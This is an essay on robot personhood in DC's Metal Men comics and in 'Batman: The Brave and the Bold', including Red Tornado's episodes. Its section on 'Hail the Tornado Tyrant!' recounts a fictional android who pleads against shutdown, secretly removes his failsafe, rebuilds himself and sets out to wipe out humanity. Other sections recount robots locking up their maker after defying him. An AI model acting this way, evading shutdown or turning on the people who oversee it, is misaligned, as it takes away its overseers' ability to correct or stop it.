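# "Clash of the Metal Men!" and the Sentient Robot Heroes of Batman: The Brave and the Bold

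## The Metal Men in the comics, 1962 to 2009

"Clash of the Metal Men!" is a 2010 episode of *Batman: The Brave and the Bold*, a Cartoon Network animated series in which Batman teams up with other DC Comics heroes. In this episode, he joins the Metal Men, six robots with feelings and distinct personalities, to rescue the scientist who built them. The Metal Men had appeared in comics for almost fifty years by then, and DC's writers had disagreed about where the robots' minds came from and what humans owed them.

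Those disagreements bear on whether the robots are persons. Personhood means the standing of a being whose life and wishes count morally for its own sake, as a human's do. Legal standing is a separate matter: the columnist of ComicMix's *The Law Is A Ass #416*, writing about a 2016 story, thinks a court would presume the Metal Men to be machines until a judge ruled that they were people. Writers of superhero comics seldom state a view on personhood outright, so a reader has to infer it from the plot. Four questions help:

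1. Does the robot have feelings and a character of its own?
2. Can it refuse its maker?
3. Does its destruction count as a death?
4. Do humans recognise it as someone?

The answers often differ within a single issue.

### Six metals, six temperaments

Writer Robert Kanigher and artist Ross Andru created the Metal Men to fill an early 1962 gap in *Showcase*, the comic DC used to try out new characters. The gap arose because the hero due to appear in issue #37 had already earned his own title. According to Black Gate's *Elementary, My Dear Metal Men*, Kanigher proposed robots with "human characteristics" that would also behave like the metals they were made of, and he and the artists produced the comic in ten days.

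In the story, Dr Will Magnus, a brilliant inventor, has built six robots, each from a single element. Gold, the leader, can stretch into a wire miles long or flatten into a sheet a millionth of an inch thick, according to Comic Book Treasury. Iron is the strongman. Lead, who is loyal and slow-witted, can spread himself into a shield against radiation. Mercury is hot-tempered and constantly boasts of being the only metal that is liquid at room temperature. Tin is weak and full of self-doubt. Platinum, also known as Tina, can spin herself into fine filaments and is in love with Magnus. A device in each robot's head, called a responsometer, supplies its intelligence and governs its behaviour. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Metal Men* remarks that Magnus, the team's bland human leader, seems to be its most robotic member.

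The robots plainly have feelings, but it is harder to say whether each has a character of its own, since Kanigher based each temperament on the robot's element and rarely let it change. Comics Archeology's *Metal Awards* says nothing about Lead except that he is slow, and calls Gold duller than almost anyone. Tin is the best counterexample. In *Showcase #37* (2010), the blogger Pat names him as a favourite because he is always frightened and always overcomes it. Tin's character therefore includes more than timidity, because he acts bravely despite it.

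### Destroyed, replaced, rebuilt

In *Showcase* #37, a prehistoric flying creature shaped like a manta ray thaws out of a glacier and attacks New York. The army turns to Magnus, who wants to leave Platinum behind, but she argues her way onto the mission. Gold lassoes the creature while Iron anchors him, but it drags them both into the air and they end up in the ocean. Colonel Caspar radios to call off the attack. In an online price guide's synopsis of the issue, Magnus replies, "There are still three of us left!", saying "us" although the three are all robots. Mercury then smothers the creature, Platinum binds it and Lead weighs it down, and it sinks into the sea, taking the last of the team with it.

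Caspar closes the issue by inviting readers to write in. Black Gate reports that 7,000 letters came in, a figure from a later letters page. The team returned in the next issue.

*Showcase* #38 opens with Caspar pleading with Magnus to build the Metal Men again. Magnus does so, but the new robots lack the old personalities and fight badly, though they look right. According to Comic Vine, when a giant robot from a hostile country attacks a ceremony in the team's honour, the new Platinum ties up her teammates, Gold misses his target and hits a fighter plane, and Iron almost destroys Lead. Magnus melts them all down, then guesses that intense aurora borealis activity had made the first robots unique. With the army's help, he recovers the original bodies and rebuilds them, and they wake with their old emotions and memories.

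The story takes a surprisingly definite position on whether someone can replace a robot. The second set had the same maker and the same metals but were not the same individuals, so Tin's identity depended on something besides his design. The sources suggest two explanations. Black Gate emphasizes the aurora, which Magnus somehow reproduces. If the aurora were all that mattered, he could presumably have made feeling robots out of fresh metal, though they would have been strangers with no past. Comic Vine and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction both emphasize that he went back for the remains. This second explanation fits better with the robots' returning memories, since they wake up as the same individuals who fell into the sea, like people coming out of a long coma.

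Nobody in the synopsis objects to the smelting of the second set, although those robots walked, took orders and had the same faces as the first. Kanigher evidently based the moral distinction on whether a robot feels, and he put the Metal Men on the same side of it as humans.

### How often can a robot die?

The Metal Men were soon dying and recovering so regularly that the reviewer at Comics Archeology kept a running count. The site's *Brave And The Bold #55* lists 27 deaths for Lead, 26 each for Iron and Tin, 22 for Gold, 21 for Mercury and 20 for Platinum. That is 142 deaths for the original six, and Nameless, a female robot Tin built as a companion, adds another five. The tally covers the main *Metal Men* series, which ran with long breaks from 1963 to 1978, and one guest appearance, in *The Brave and the Bold* #55 (1964). It leaves out later guest appearances, and it is unclear whether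 it includes the *Showcase* issues. The tally also depends on what the reviewer considers a death. Lead, for example, gets an extra one in #55 because he needed Magnus's help to revive.

Magnus's repairs weaken the drama somewhat, because if he can restore a robot with its memories intact, its destruction is more like an injury than a death. One commenter on Pat's *Showcase #37* goes further, arguing that the repairs removed any element of tragedy or self-sacrifice from the stories. But the characters still treat destruction as serious. In #55, Uranium, an earlier robot of Magnus's, sabotages the robots, and they perish one after another in the laboratory. The Comics Archeology reviewer, who otherwise thinks Magnus a psychopath, calls his reaction the most human he has ever been. The robots also could not count on coming back, since someone had to find their remains and want to rebuild them.

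### Platinum and the faulty responsometer

Platinum believes she is a real woman, and Magnus spends much of the series telling her she is not. Alan Stewart, in *Metal Men #45 (Apr.-May, 1976)* (2026), notes that Magnus consistently blamed her love for him on a "faulty responsometer" and would not acknowledge it as real. He also threatened to send her to a science museum, and a flashback in *Metal Men* #1 shows that he once did so, according to Classic Comic Books' *Metal Men*.

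His diagnosis is weak, because every feeling the robots have comes from a responsometer, including the courage and loyalty that Magnus relies on in battle. If a mechanical origin makes Platinum's love unreal, it makes Tin's bravery unreal too. Her love differs in that Magnus finds it inconvenient. Classic Comic Books reads this as part of a wider pattern in which people want the Metal Men to behave like pure robots and reject them for showing too much personality. It also compares Platinum's fight for a place on the missions with the barriers that women faced. The comics themselves put Magnus partly in the wrong. In the 1976 revival he has lost his sanity, and he recovers it when Platinum tells him that she loves him, which one of Stewart's readers found too convenient.

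### The maker as machine

In *Metal Men* #6 (1964), Kanigher reversed the usual roles by turning Magnus into a robot. The team is flying home from a planet where Platinum has inspired enslaved robots to rise against their owners. When a meteor lodges in the hull, Magnus goes outside to free it, and Platinum is badly damaged while shielding him. He repairs her and, according to DC Database's synopsis, scolds Mercury for always scorning her. But cosmic radiation has got into Magnus's spacesuit, and it transforms him over the following days.

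Platinum is overjoyed until she discovers that the new Magnus feels nothing. According to Comic Vine, he threatens to scrap Tin unless Tin can prove his worth. When a comet-like creature chases another rocket, Gold asks to help the crew, but Magnus refuses. The Metal Men go anyway and save the ship. Magnus is furious and threatens to melt them all down once they reach Earth, so when they arrive, they lock him in his laboratory and start looking for a cure.

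While imprisoned in the laboratory, Magnus builds the Gas Gang, robots based on oxygen, helium, chloroform, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. They are robots from the start in the comics, whereas the 2010 episode makes them former human scientists. The gang blast their way out and nearly win. Chloroform overcomes the Metal Men with laughing gas, Oxygen makes them rust, and Helium swells up until he has trapped them in a room. Gold finally plugs himself into the wall, wraps his body around Magnus and the gang, and conducts enough heat to vaporise the gang. The radiation's effects on Magnus fade with time, and once he is human again he returns a little of Platinum's affection.

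This story is the clearest early example of the robots' ability to refuse their maker. They disobey a direct order for the sake of strangers, knowing that Magnus can destroy them, and Kanigher clearly presents them as right. But their refusal is limited, because Magnus is not himself and they lock him up only to restore the man whose orders they normally follow. No one mourns the Gas Gang, just as no one mourned the replacements of 1962.

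### Batman and the robots

Batman is sceptical of the Metal Men when he meets them in *The Brave and the Bold* #74 (1967), written by Bob Haney. He encounters Magnus's team at the First International Robot Exposition, along with a Dr Daedalus and his robot Icarus. Robots then begin committing crimes, and Batman learns that someone has tampered with a projector at the exposition to control any robot that watched the screen. According to CLZ's summary, *Rampant Run The Robots*, a special coating protects Icarus, while the Metal Men are immune but cannot explain why. This makes Batman suspicious, so he accuses them and has the police arrest them. He later realises that Daedalus and Icarus have framed them. He tracks down the loot, and the Metal Men free themselves and help to catch the culprits. DC's synopsis, in DC Universe Infinite's *The Brave and the Bold (1955-) #74*, describes Batman's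 "anti-robot bias" as cured by the end.

Arresting the Metal Men is a kind of respect, because it implies that they can be held responsible for a crime, whereas police would impound a dangerous machine. Batman wrongly judges them by what they are made of, then corrects his mistake by looking at the evidence, as he would with a human suspect.

Other humans were slower to accept the Metal Men as people. In *Metal Men* #45 (1976), a hotel refuses the team rooms because they are not human, according to Key Collector Comics. Batman doubts them again in *The Brave and the Bold* #187 (1982), by a different writer, Charlie Boatner. Magnus has tried to destroy Nameless and programmed the Metal Men to forget her. Batman begins by calling them real heroes, but when they cannot remember her he shouts, "Are you just machines!?" He still helps them recover their memories. Platinum Man, a robot whom Magnus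 had abandoned along with Nameless, tells his maker, "We're not experiments—we're alive!" Tin and Nameless marry, and moments later she dies carrying off a bomb.

Splice Today's *Sad Robots Face Discrimination and Die* (2017) interprets the issue as a muddled allegory of discrimination, in which Magnus faces no consequences for what he did and the robots still stay loyal to him. The criticism seems fair. Boatner treats a robot's death as a real loss, but the robot who argues for its own personhood is the villain, and Magnus goes unpunished.

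### Human minds, and back again

In 1993 DC published a four-issue *Metal Men* series by Mike Carlin, Dan Jurgens and Brett Breeding that retconned the team's origin, rewriting what earlier stories had established. *The Secret (Post-Crisis) Origin of the Metal Men (circa 1993)* (2012), a fan's account, describes the new version. Magnus had never built minds. He and his colleagues had six blank robots that they could not bring to life, until an experiment with "deprivation rays" went wrong and transferred the minds of six people into the robots. Gold was Magnus's brother Mike, and Platinum was Mike's wife Sharon. Two other scientists became Iron and Mercury, the janitor became Tin, and a man delivering pizza became Lead. Magnus stored their barely living bodies on ice, hoping to reverse the accident. The responsometers, which Sharon had designed, deadened pain and emotion in everyone except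 her, because hers was faulty, and the six gradually forgot who they had been.

Almost everything in the older stories gets a new explanation. Platinum is right to think she is a real woman, and her love is what remains of Sharon's attachment to Will. Magnus is cold to her out of guilt. Cosmic Teams' *The Metal Men* explains that Magnus rebuilt the robots each time by moving their minds into new responsometers, which did some harm to their comatose bodies. After an attack destroys those bodies, he can no longer transfer the minds, so Gold dies permanently when an enemy crushes his responsometer. Iron visits his children and finds that they have a stepfather.

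The blogger thought this bordered on brilliant but disliked it. When asked to choose between humans in metal bodies and the old version, he and his daughter both answered "Just Robots!" Cosmic Teams points out that the human-minds story also leaves it unclear how the many other robots Magnus built became sentient. Nameless is even harder to explain, because Tin built her.

DC withdrew the retcon in *52*, a weekly comic published in 2006 and 2007. DCU Guide's *52 #14* credits that issue's story to Geoff Johns, Grant Morrison, Greg Rucka and Mark Waid. Magnus, who had ended the 1993 series as a robot himself, is human again and taking medication. His Metal Men no longer work. The responsometer now holds an "artificial soul", and he cannot recreate the souls he has lost. In #14, according to DC Database's *52 Vol 1 14*, two government agents ask to study the robots as a basis for new weapons.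 He refuses, resumes trying to wake the robots, and gets Mercury running again. In #22, the government sends evil versions of Lead, Iron and Platinum to attack his home.

In the same issue, Magnus tells Mercury that he had suffered a breakdown and had believed the robots were his flesh-and-blood friends. DC Database's *52 Vol 1 22* quotes him as saying, "For a while I even thought I was a machine". DC's 1993 story had presented the humans inside the Metal Men as real, but this issue made them a delusion caused by Magnus's illness.

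Carlin's version gave the robots' feelings more weight by giving them a human source, which suggests that DC's writers doubted in 1993 that a built mind was enough. The reversal in 2006 does not necessarily mean that they had stopped doubting it. DC was revising much of its fictional history that year, and Morrison has said that the 1976 revival influenced him, so fondness for the older comics may explain the change as well as any view about minds does. The phrase "artificial soul" also suggests that circuitry alone still seemed too little. In the *Metal Men* series that followed in 2007, Magnus uses the responsometer to send a signal to the elements themselves, and the gold of an engagement ring speaks to him, which makes the mind something that he partly found. But DC did not bring back the human donors, and in the stories it was printing in the back pages of *Doom Patrol* in 2009, a few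 months before the episode aired, the robots and their neuroses were Magnus's own creations.

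## The series and its first robot hero, 2008 to 2009

When the Metal Men appeared on *Batman: The Brave and the Bold* in January 2010, the series already had a robot hero, Red Tornado, an android who fights with whirlwinds. Two of the first season's stories are about whether he can feel anything. He tries to experience Christmas in the first, and in the second he builds a son whom he ends up destroying.

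### A lighter Batman

James Tucker and Michael Jelenic developed the series for Warner Bros. Animation. Tucker, who also produced it, told the fan site The World's Finest in *Backstage* that he wanted a "friendlier more approachable Batman", partly so that younger viewers could meet the character as his own generation had. He took much of the look from comics of the 1950s and 1960s, the period fans call the Silver Age. He told DCAU Resource that he kept pictures from them in his office, next to stills from old films and television, to show his crew what he wanted. AWN's *Your Father's Batman* traces the show's premise to the comic *The Brave and the Bold*, in which Batman shared each issue with a different hero.

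Most episodes open with a teaser, a short adventure before the titles, followed by a longer story in which Batman teams up with someone else. In CBR's *Making Batman Braver & Bolder*, Tucker describes the teasers as "little three-minute episodes in and of themselves". They are usually unrelated to the main story, and they gave him room for obscure heroes who might not need a full episode.

Cartoon Network broadcast the first episode on 14 November 2008 and the last on 18 November 2011. Critics at Large (2012) puts the end of the run in August 2011, but *Mitefall!*, Andrew and klammed's review of the finale, gives the November date. One of the 65 episodes, "The Mask of Matches Malone!" from the second season, came out even later, on iTunes on 5 December 2011.

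### What Red Tornado wants for Christmas

Adam Beechen wrote "Invasion of the Secret Santas!", which aired on 12 December 2008. Morris (2013), in *Batman*, sets the story in Gotham City, but more detailed recaps place it in a small town where Red Tornado passes as a human archaeology professor named Ulthoon. According to The Nostalgia Spot's scene-by-scene account, *Dec. 18*, he leaves a lecture, pulls off his false face and saves two children from a runaway truck. Their father thanks him and mentions the Christmas spirit, which the boy describes as a tingling inside. When Red Tornado admits he has never felt it, the girl laughs and tells him, "Of course you can't, you're a robot!" The whole family joins in the laughter, and he looks hurt.

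He then treats Christmas as a research problem. He reads a book on the holiday spirit, covers his house in decorations, puts on a festive sweater and sings "Jingle Bells" in a monotone at the family's door until they slam it on him. Back home, he writes an equation on a chalkboard that combines decorations, lights, presents and carols, and cannot work out why he still feels nothing.

Fun Haus, a criminal who uses toys as weapons, interrupts him by attacking the town with flying saucers. Red Tornado helps Batman destroy them, and Batman asks why he cares whether anyone ruins Christmas. Red Tornado replies that he lacks the Christmas spirit, which Batman calls overrated. Red Tornado still gives him a mug with the words "World's Greatest Detective" on it. He wants nothing in return, because he has learned that the giving is what matters, but he is puzzled that giving has not brought him the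 spirit either. When he asks whether it is a tingling sensation, Batman replies, "When you start tingling, I'd see a repairman."

Flashbacks show why Batman dislikes the day. As a spoiled boy, he smashes a present from his father, an old family nutcracker, because he wanted a different toy. His parents take him to a film to make up for it, and a robber shoots them both on the way home. So Batman could have the feeling Red Tornado is looking for, but he avoids it.

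On Christmas morning, Fun Haus's toys rob the families who unwrap them, then combine into a giant robot with Fun Haus inside. Red Tornado attacks it and opens vents in his body to get more power. Batman shouts at him to stop because his body cannot take the strain. Red Tornado keeps going, and the giant breaks apart as cracks spread across him. He notices a tingling sensation, then explodes. Batman picks up the head, calls him an old friend and urges him to hang on. Technicians from STAR Labs, a research company in DC's stories, collect the pieces. Red Tornado, now a head on a torso, tells Batman that it was an amazing feeling, and Batman wishes him a merry Christmas.

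The advance synopsis in ComicMix's *Red Tornado Makes Debut on 'The Brave & Bold' Tonight* promised that Red Tornado "finds his holiday spirit". *Merry Christmas! (2013)*, a blog review, also says his sacrifice won him his wish, but adds that the feeling did not last. The Nostalgia Spot leaves it to the viewer to decide whether he felt something or merely malfunctioned. Beechen seems to have wanted this doubt, because Batman's joke about the repairman suggests a mechanical explanation well before the tingling starts.

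The tingling is poor evidence for or against Red Tornado having feelings. He treats a child's description of a feeling as a definition, so he spends the story waiting for a physical symptom. The tingling might well come from his body being about to explode, but human emotions have physical symptoms too, so a mechanical cause would not show that he felt nothing. His behaviour before the explosion is more persuasive. He wants something badly enough to keep trying after he fails, he looks wounded when people laugh at him, and he chooses a present that suits the recipient.

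Beechen's answers to the other questions about personhood are less clear. Red Tornado has no maker in the story to disobey, but he ignores Batman's order to stop and nearly dies as a result. He stays destroyed for about a scene. Andew, in *Invasion of the Secret Santas!*, was shocked to see Batman holding a severed head in a children's programme, but Red Tornado's repair makes his death more like an injury, much as Magnus's repairs did in the comics. As for recognition, the family is grateful to Red Tornado but still finds the idea of his having feelings funny. Batman comes closest to treating him as a person, without deciding what he is.

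Nobody extends the same concern to the robot Santas that Fun Haus sends into the streets. Batman sets one on fire and punches the head off another in front of two children, then tells them to pretend they did not see it. These robots have fixed smiles and can say only "Ho ho ho", so the story gives no reason to think they feel anything. Like Kanigher in 1962, Beechen mourns only the robots that have an inner life.

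### A son with feelings

In February 2009, "Deep Cover for Batman!" introduced Silver Cyclone, Red Tornado's evil counterpart from a parallel Earth. TV Tropes' *Batman* describes how he betrays his fellow villains, locks them up and rambles about setting off a bomb until an exploding playing card takes his head off. "Hail the Tornado Tyrant!", written by J.M. DeMatteis and aired on 5 June 2009, also has a villainous robot, but it shows how he becomes a villain. He is Red Tornado's son, and DeMatteis gave him the names Tornado Champion and Tornado Tyrant, which in the comics were earlier identities of Red Tornado himself.

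The story opens in a laboratory, where Batman finds a figure under a sheet. According to Fandom's *Hail the Tornado Tyrant!*, Red Tornado says he has built an improved version of himself that has the emotions he lacks, and he wants Batman to verify the results. *The Great Batman (2016)*, another recap, adds that Batman assumes Red Tornado invited him to share the moment with a friend. Batman warns him that creating life in a laboratory is dangerous. Red Tornado answers that he has installed a failsafe in case anything goes wrong with "my son", and the phrase startles Batman.

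The new android, Tornado Champion, wakes without emotions and points out that he and Red Tornado cannot be father and son. Red Tornado expects the emotions to develop and meanwhile takes him to fight Major Disaster, a criminal threatening the city with a hurricane and demanding $500 million. Champion turns the villain's lightning back on him, and Red Tornado says he is proud. Major Disaster then nearly destroys Champion with one last bolt. As Red Tornado holds him, light bursts from Champion's face, and he smiles and says, "Father!"

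Red Tornado concludes that the shock switched on his son's emotional circuits. The two travel the world stopping disasters and criminals while Batman watches from a distance. Champion is eager and affectionate, but he asks questions his father struggles to answer, and Red Tornado cannot logically explain why human kindness is worthwhile. At a burning building, Champion rescues two children, who shrink from him. Their parents also fear him, the police order him to back away, and he loses his temper.

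Afterwards, on a beach, Champion apologises but cannot understand why people fear him. He insists that he is human, according to Fandom's synopsis, while *The Great Batman* says that he sees himself as a person. The difference matters because an android is not human but might still be a person. Red Tornado tells him that people fear what they do not understand and will accept him in time. Champion does not believe it and flies off.

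When Major Disaster breaks out of prison and injures Red Tornado, Champion beats Major Disaster and moves in to kill him. Batman deflects the blow and tells Champion that justice is different from revenge. Champion replies that he is above human morality and knocks Batman aside. Red Tornado reminds Champion that they serve humankind, but Champion calls humans a disease. Batman stuns Champion with an electrified Batarang, his bat-shaped throwing weapon.

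Back in the laboratory, Red Tornado wants to repair his son, but Batman says that Champion is too dangerous and that Red Tornado must use the failsafe. Champion begs his father not to, but Red Tornado sees no other logical choice and activates it. He and Batman leave without knowing that Champion has already removed it. Champion rebuilds himself as the much larger Tornado Tyrant, sends a tidal wave into Coast City and announces that he will wipe out humanity.

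Red Tornado and Batman go after the Tyrant with a scrambler that can erase his programming. The Tyrant crushes Red Tornado, his father, between two cars. Red Tornado keeps arguing that humans are capable of love, and when the Tyrant scoffs, Red Tornado tells him that love created him. Batman plants the scrambler in the Tyrant's head. Red Tornado then drives his hands into his son's chest and, as Newman (2020) describes it in *Batman*, can only look away as the Tyrant asks, "Father?"

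### What the plot blames

Batman's second objection is better than his first. He first says that making life in a laboratory is dangerous, but he does not say what will go wrong, and he is speaking to a machine he trusts with his life. His second objection rests on something Champion did, because it comes after Champion has tried to kill a beaten man and attacked the people who stopped him. Red Tornado argues that emotion is worth having, that a failsafe limits the danger, and that both his son Champion and the public need time. The failsafe is the weak part of his case, because it protects people only if Champion leaves it alone and Red Tornado is willing to use it. Champion has also lived since his first day with a switch that can end his life.

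By the end, Red Tornado agrees with Batman's first objection. He says that he should never have tried to create a son and that he had no basis for attempting to make something human. Little in the plot supports this view, however. Red Tornado is himself an artificial mind and has been a hero throughout. Champion was harmless when he first woke up, and the trouble began only after he started to have feelings.

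That points towards emotion, and Newman reads the story this way, with the jolt to Champion's emotional circuits opening him to aggression and vengeance. Champion does turn murderous only once he can feel, and he does so because someone has hurt his father. But the same circuits made him curious and loving, and DeMatteis has Red Tornado defend humanity by appealing to love, so the cause is more plausibly strong emotion in someone who has had no time to learn to manage it than emotion in general. Batman has the same kind of grievance, since a criminal killed his parents, but he has had most of a lifetime to learn the difference between justice and revenge.

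Fandom's *Red Tornado (The Brave and the Bold)* puts more weight on how people treated Champion. In its account, he could not cope with their distrust, mistook it for hatred and decided to hate them back. The order of events fits this account, since the rescued children recoil from him before he says anything against humanity, and he sets out to exterminate people only after his father has tried to shut him down as Champion pleaded. But bad treatment cannot be the whole explanation, because Red Tornado had also put up with mockery without becoming violent. According to Fandom's *Tornado Tyrant*, the Tyrant also means to eradicate mankind to ensure the planet's survival, a reason unrelated to his own injuries.

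Lightning damage could also explain the change in Champion. According to the network's synopsis, which appears with Andrew's review in *Hail the Tornado Tyrant!*, the experiment goes awry after Major Disaster's attack. Red Tornado later speaks of software anomalies. But Champion was cheerful and affectionate for some time afterwards, which makes damage a less convincing explanation than new feelings and a hostile public acting together. Andrew thought the change was so rushed that Champion seemed to acquire a superiority complex at random. He has a point, and the story's length of about twenty minutes is a reason not to draw too exact a lesson from how Red Tornado's son becomes a tyrant.

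### A machine's death and a machine's grief

Champion clearly has feelings, and he can refuse his maker more completely than the Metal Men ever did. They disobeyed Magnus to save strangers, whereas Champion wants to kill. Only the villain challenges what Champion's father says about serving humankind. DeMatteis does let Champion ask why he should serve people who fear him, but Red Tornado can only tell him to be patient.

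Humans also hold Champion to a different standard from the other offender in the story. Major Disaster threatens a whole city and is sent to prison, but when Champion attempts one killing, Batman and Red Tornado decide within a scene to switch him off for good. The only alternative anyone raises is repair, and nobody suggests a trial or prison. Batman had argued with Champion about morality as one would with a person, yet he recommends switching him off as one would a faulty appliance. A prison might not have held Champion, and by the time he attacks Coast City they have little choice but to stop him by force. But when they first shut him down, he is lying in a laboratory, asking for his life.

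The son's destruction counts as a death for the viewer, and DeMatteis makes it final. Red Tornado melts down the remains, so nobody can rebuild his son as Magnus rebuilt the Metal Men and STAR Labs rebuilt Red Tornado. Andrew felt that Red Tornado's earlier repair had spoiled the suspense, because a hero who has already survived as a severed head seems unlikely to come to permanent harm. That is true of Red Tornado, but the repair also makes the loss of his son harsher, because it shows that robots can be rebuilt and he chooses not to do it.

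Batman tries to console Red Tornado by saying that anyone who could speak about love as he did may have found his own humanity. Red Tornado denies it, saying that he was only repeating what he had seen and read, and that he is a machine, as Champion was. If that is true, his claim that love had created his son was false, and it is hard to see why he built him. According to Fandom's episode summary, he was lonely, which is already a feeling. After Batman leaves, a single tear falls from Red Tornado's eye, and he decides to run a diagnostic. He is treating his grief as a malfunction, much as Batman had joked at Christmas that a robot who starts tingling should see a repairman.

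## The episode of January 2010

Cartoon Network first showed "Clash of the Metal Men!" on Friday 29 January 2010, less than eight months after the series showed Red Tornado destroying his son. The episode introduced six robots who set out to save their maker. It is the seventh episode of the second season and the 33rd overall, with production code 207. Ben Jones directed it and Thomas Pugsley wrote it. Microsoft's *Death Race to Oblivion*, a store listing for the season, rates it TV-G, the American rating for programmes suitable for all ages.

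At least one preview gave the wrong date. LEEE777 (2010) wrote in *The Metal Men Hits Cartoon Network in Batman* that the episode would air on "Friday, January 27". The 27th was a Wednesday, and the post went up that day, which may explain the mistake. The World's Finest, relaying the network's announcement, gave the correct date and a time of 7:30 p.m. Eastern.

Sources also differ on Magnus's first name. He is usually called Will, as in the comics, but some cast lists for the series list him as Milton. Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki's *Doc Magnus* gives his full name as William Milton Magnus, which fits both.

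Diedrich Bader plays Batman. Six other actors voice the Metal Men, and each of them has a second part in the main story:

| Actor | Metal Man | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Lang | Gold | Hydrogen |
| Brian Bloom | Iron | Oxygen |
| Bill Fagerbakke | Lead | Helium |
| Hynden Walch | Platinum | Carbon Dioxide |
| Corey Burton | Mercury | Doc Magnus |
| Dee Bradley Baker | Tin | Chemo |

Four of the actors therefore play both a Metal Man and a member of the Gas Gang, the team of villains who kidnap Magnus. The gang's other two members, Chloroform and Nitrogen, have no lines. The doubling is probably just a way to use fewer actors, though a viewer could take it as a hint that the teams mirror each other. Voice actors in animation often play several parts, and Burton also voices Red Tornado, Silver Cyclone and Batman's father in this series.

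### From Chemo to the volcano

In the teaser, Aquaman helps Batman defeat a gang of pirates, then goes home to Atlantis and finds it overrun by clones of Starro, an alien starfish that controls minds. He meets the Faceless Hunter, who is preparing for Starro's invasion, and falls under Starro's control.

The main story begins with Batman fighting Chemo, a giant walking vessel of toxic chemicals. In the comics, a scientist named Ramsey Norton used the vessel to store waste from his failed experiments, until a discarded growth formula brought it to life. Kanigher introduced Chemo in *Showcase* #39 (1962) as an opponent for the Metal Men, so it suits their first television adventure. Chemo had also appeared in the series a year earlier, in "Journey to the Center of the Bat!", where it made Batman so ill that the Atom and Aquaman had to shrink and travel through his body to cure him.

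Batman meets the Metal Men during this second fight, and according to showsplus.app they defeat Chemo together. Published summaries do not explain how.

Magnus's history comes mostly from the Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki. He trained in Elementics, a fictional combination of chemistry and robotics, then founded his own laboratory and recruited six scientists to help him make the world a better place. After what the wiki calls a "horrible accident", he considered retiring but kept working and completed the responsometer, which in this version is a microcomputer that can turn any construct into a "sentient and independent humanoid". He put one into each of six metal robots.

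The Gas Gang then abduct Magnus and take him to their lair in a volcano. In the English synopsis on TheTVDB, an online television database, the Metal Men turn to Batman for help, but in the German one he offers it immediately. It is unclear how they find the volcano. According to the Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki, Magnus saved his back-up files on Platinum every night. This might have given Batman a lead, but the wiki does not connect it to the search.

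The kidnappers turn out to be Magnus's former colleagues, the scientists he thought had died in the accident. They had been developing a gas that could trigger volcanic eruptions and cause mass destruction, and the accident turned them into gas. According to Comic Vine, they had been plotting before the accident to use Magnus's laboratory for evil purposes. The Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki gives their motive as money.

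Their gaseous bodies are fading, and they need Magnus to build robot bodies to contain them. Some accounts say they force him, but the wiki says they trick him. If they trick him, he may be trying to save colleagues he had mourned, whereas if they force him, he is only a prisoner following orders. Both accounts could be true if he starts the work willingly and learns their plan too late.

Hydrogen's new body resembles a hydrogen bomb. Helium is a rubbery container that expands and Chloroform is a tank full of holes, as in the comics. The designers gave Nitrogen the body of the comics' Carbon Dioxide, a walking crystal of dry ice, and gave Carbon Dioxide the body of the comics' Carbon Monoxide, a Bunsen burner with a head of flame. Carbon Dioxide appears in the episode, voiced by Walch, but Carbon Monoxide does not. Comic Vine incorrectly reports that Nitrogen replaced Carbon Dioxide, probably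 because Nitrogen has Carbon Dioxide's body from the comics.

Once they have their bodies, the gang strap Magnus to a container of chemicals and lower it into the volcano. Batman and the Metal Men come to rescue him. At some point the gang trap them in a cage with a force field, which Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki's *Energy Grid Cage* lists as one of Magnus's inventions. Batman works out that an electromagnetic pulse would break it. He takes the battery from his scanner and touches it to Iron, whose metal body helps produce the pulse that destroys the cage.

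The Gas Gang then combine their robot bodies and overpower the heroes. The Metal Men also join with Batman, which The World's Finest describes as a spontaneous decision. They presumably do so after the gang have combined, but the summaries do not confirm this. It is also unclear whether the robots form armour around Batman or take him into Alloy, the giant body they can make by merging.

Batman finally throws a torch at the gang. The explosion destroys their robot bodies but leaves the gases alive, fused into one deadly cloud that chases Batman, Magnus and the robots. Batman destroys the cloud by setting the Batplane to self-destruct. According to Comic Vine, he ionizes the gases, or strips electrons from their atoms or molecules, which may be how the episode explains why the blast works. Back at the laboratory, Magnus rebuilds the Metal Men's bodies.

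### Human villains in robot bodies

The German synopsis on TheTVDB wrongly describes the Gas Gang as a group of robots. Magnus built a robot Gas Gang in the 1964 comic, but the episode's villains are human scientists whose bodies have turned to gas and who acquire robot bodies as containers during the story. The description on showsplus.app, "living gases", is closer but omits their human past. Cartoon Network's own synopsis names the gang without describing it, so a translator who knew the comics, or had only seen pictures of the final fight, could easily have guessed wrong.

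The mistake changes the story considerably, making it a contest between well-behaved and badly behaved robots. In the actual episode, Magnus built the heroes' minds, while the villains' minds were originally human. By the final fight both teams have metal bodies made by Magnus, so neither their material nor their maker can explain why only one team is good.

Pugsley's plot also resembles DC's 1993 retcon. In both, an accident in Magnus's laboratory leaves six people in robot bodies, but in the episode those people are the villains, and the Metal Men have artificial minds, as they did in 1962. No published interview seems to settle whether Pugsley had the 1993 comic in mind. He may simply have wanted a quick way to give the Gas Gang a grudge and a link to Magnus.

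Pugsley seems to judge characters by what they choose to do, with what they are made of mattering mainly for the fights. Batman and Magnus are human and on the right side, while Chemo, which came to life in a laboratory, is on the wrong one, so the episode probably does not prefer machines to people. The villainous scientists were working on a weapon before they lost their human bodies in the accident, and they keep the same aims through three kinds of body. In the 1964 story, by contrast, becoming a robot made Magnus cruel.

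### Affection or design

The four questions about personhood are harder to answer for this episode than for Red Tornado's stories because its plot leaves less time for the robots' private wishes. On the first question, the Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki says that each Metal Man developed its own personality, and that Magnus came to love them as his children and acted as their "surrogate father". These are a fan editor's descriptions, not lines from the script. The robots' actions are better evidence, since they go into a volcano for Magnus when he cannot order them to.

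This could be affection, but there are at least two other explanations. Magnus built the device that gives the robots their minds, and he might have built in devotion to himself, even without meaning to. It could also come from need, since according to the wiki he often has to rebuild the robots after a battle, and he is the only person known to be able to repair them.

The need for repairs alone does not explain much of the robots' loyalty, since going to the volcano puts them in the kind of danger that makes repairs necessary. It is harder to rule out that Magnus designed their loyalty, but that would not necessarily make it false. A human child does not choose to become attached to a parent, and the attachment owes a great deal to biology and dependence, yet few people would call it unreal for that reason. Magnus's old argument that Platinum's love was not real because a faulty responsometer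 caused it had the same weakness.

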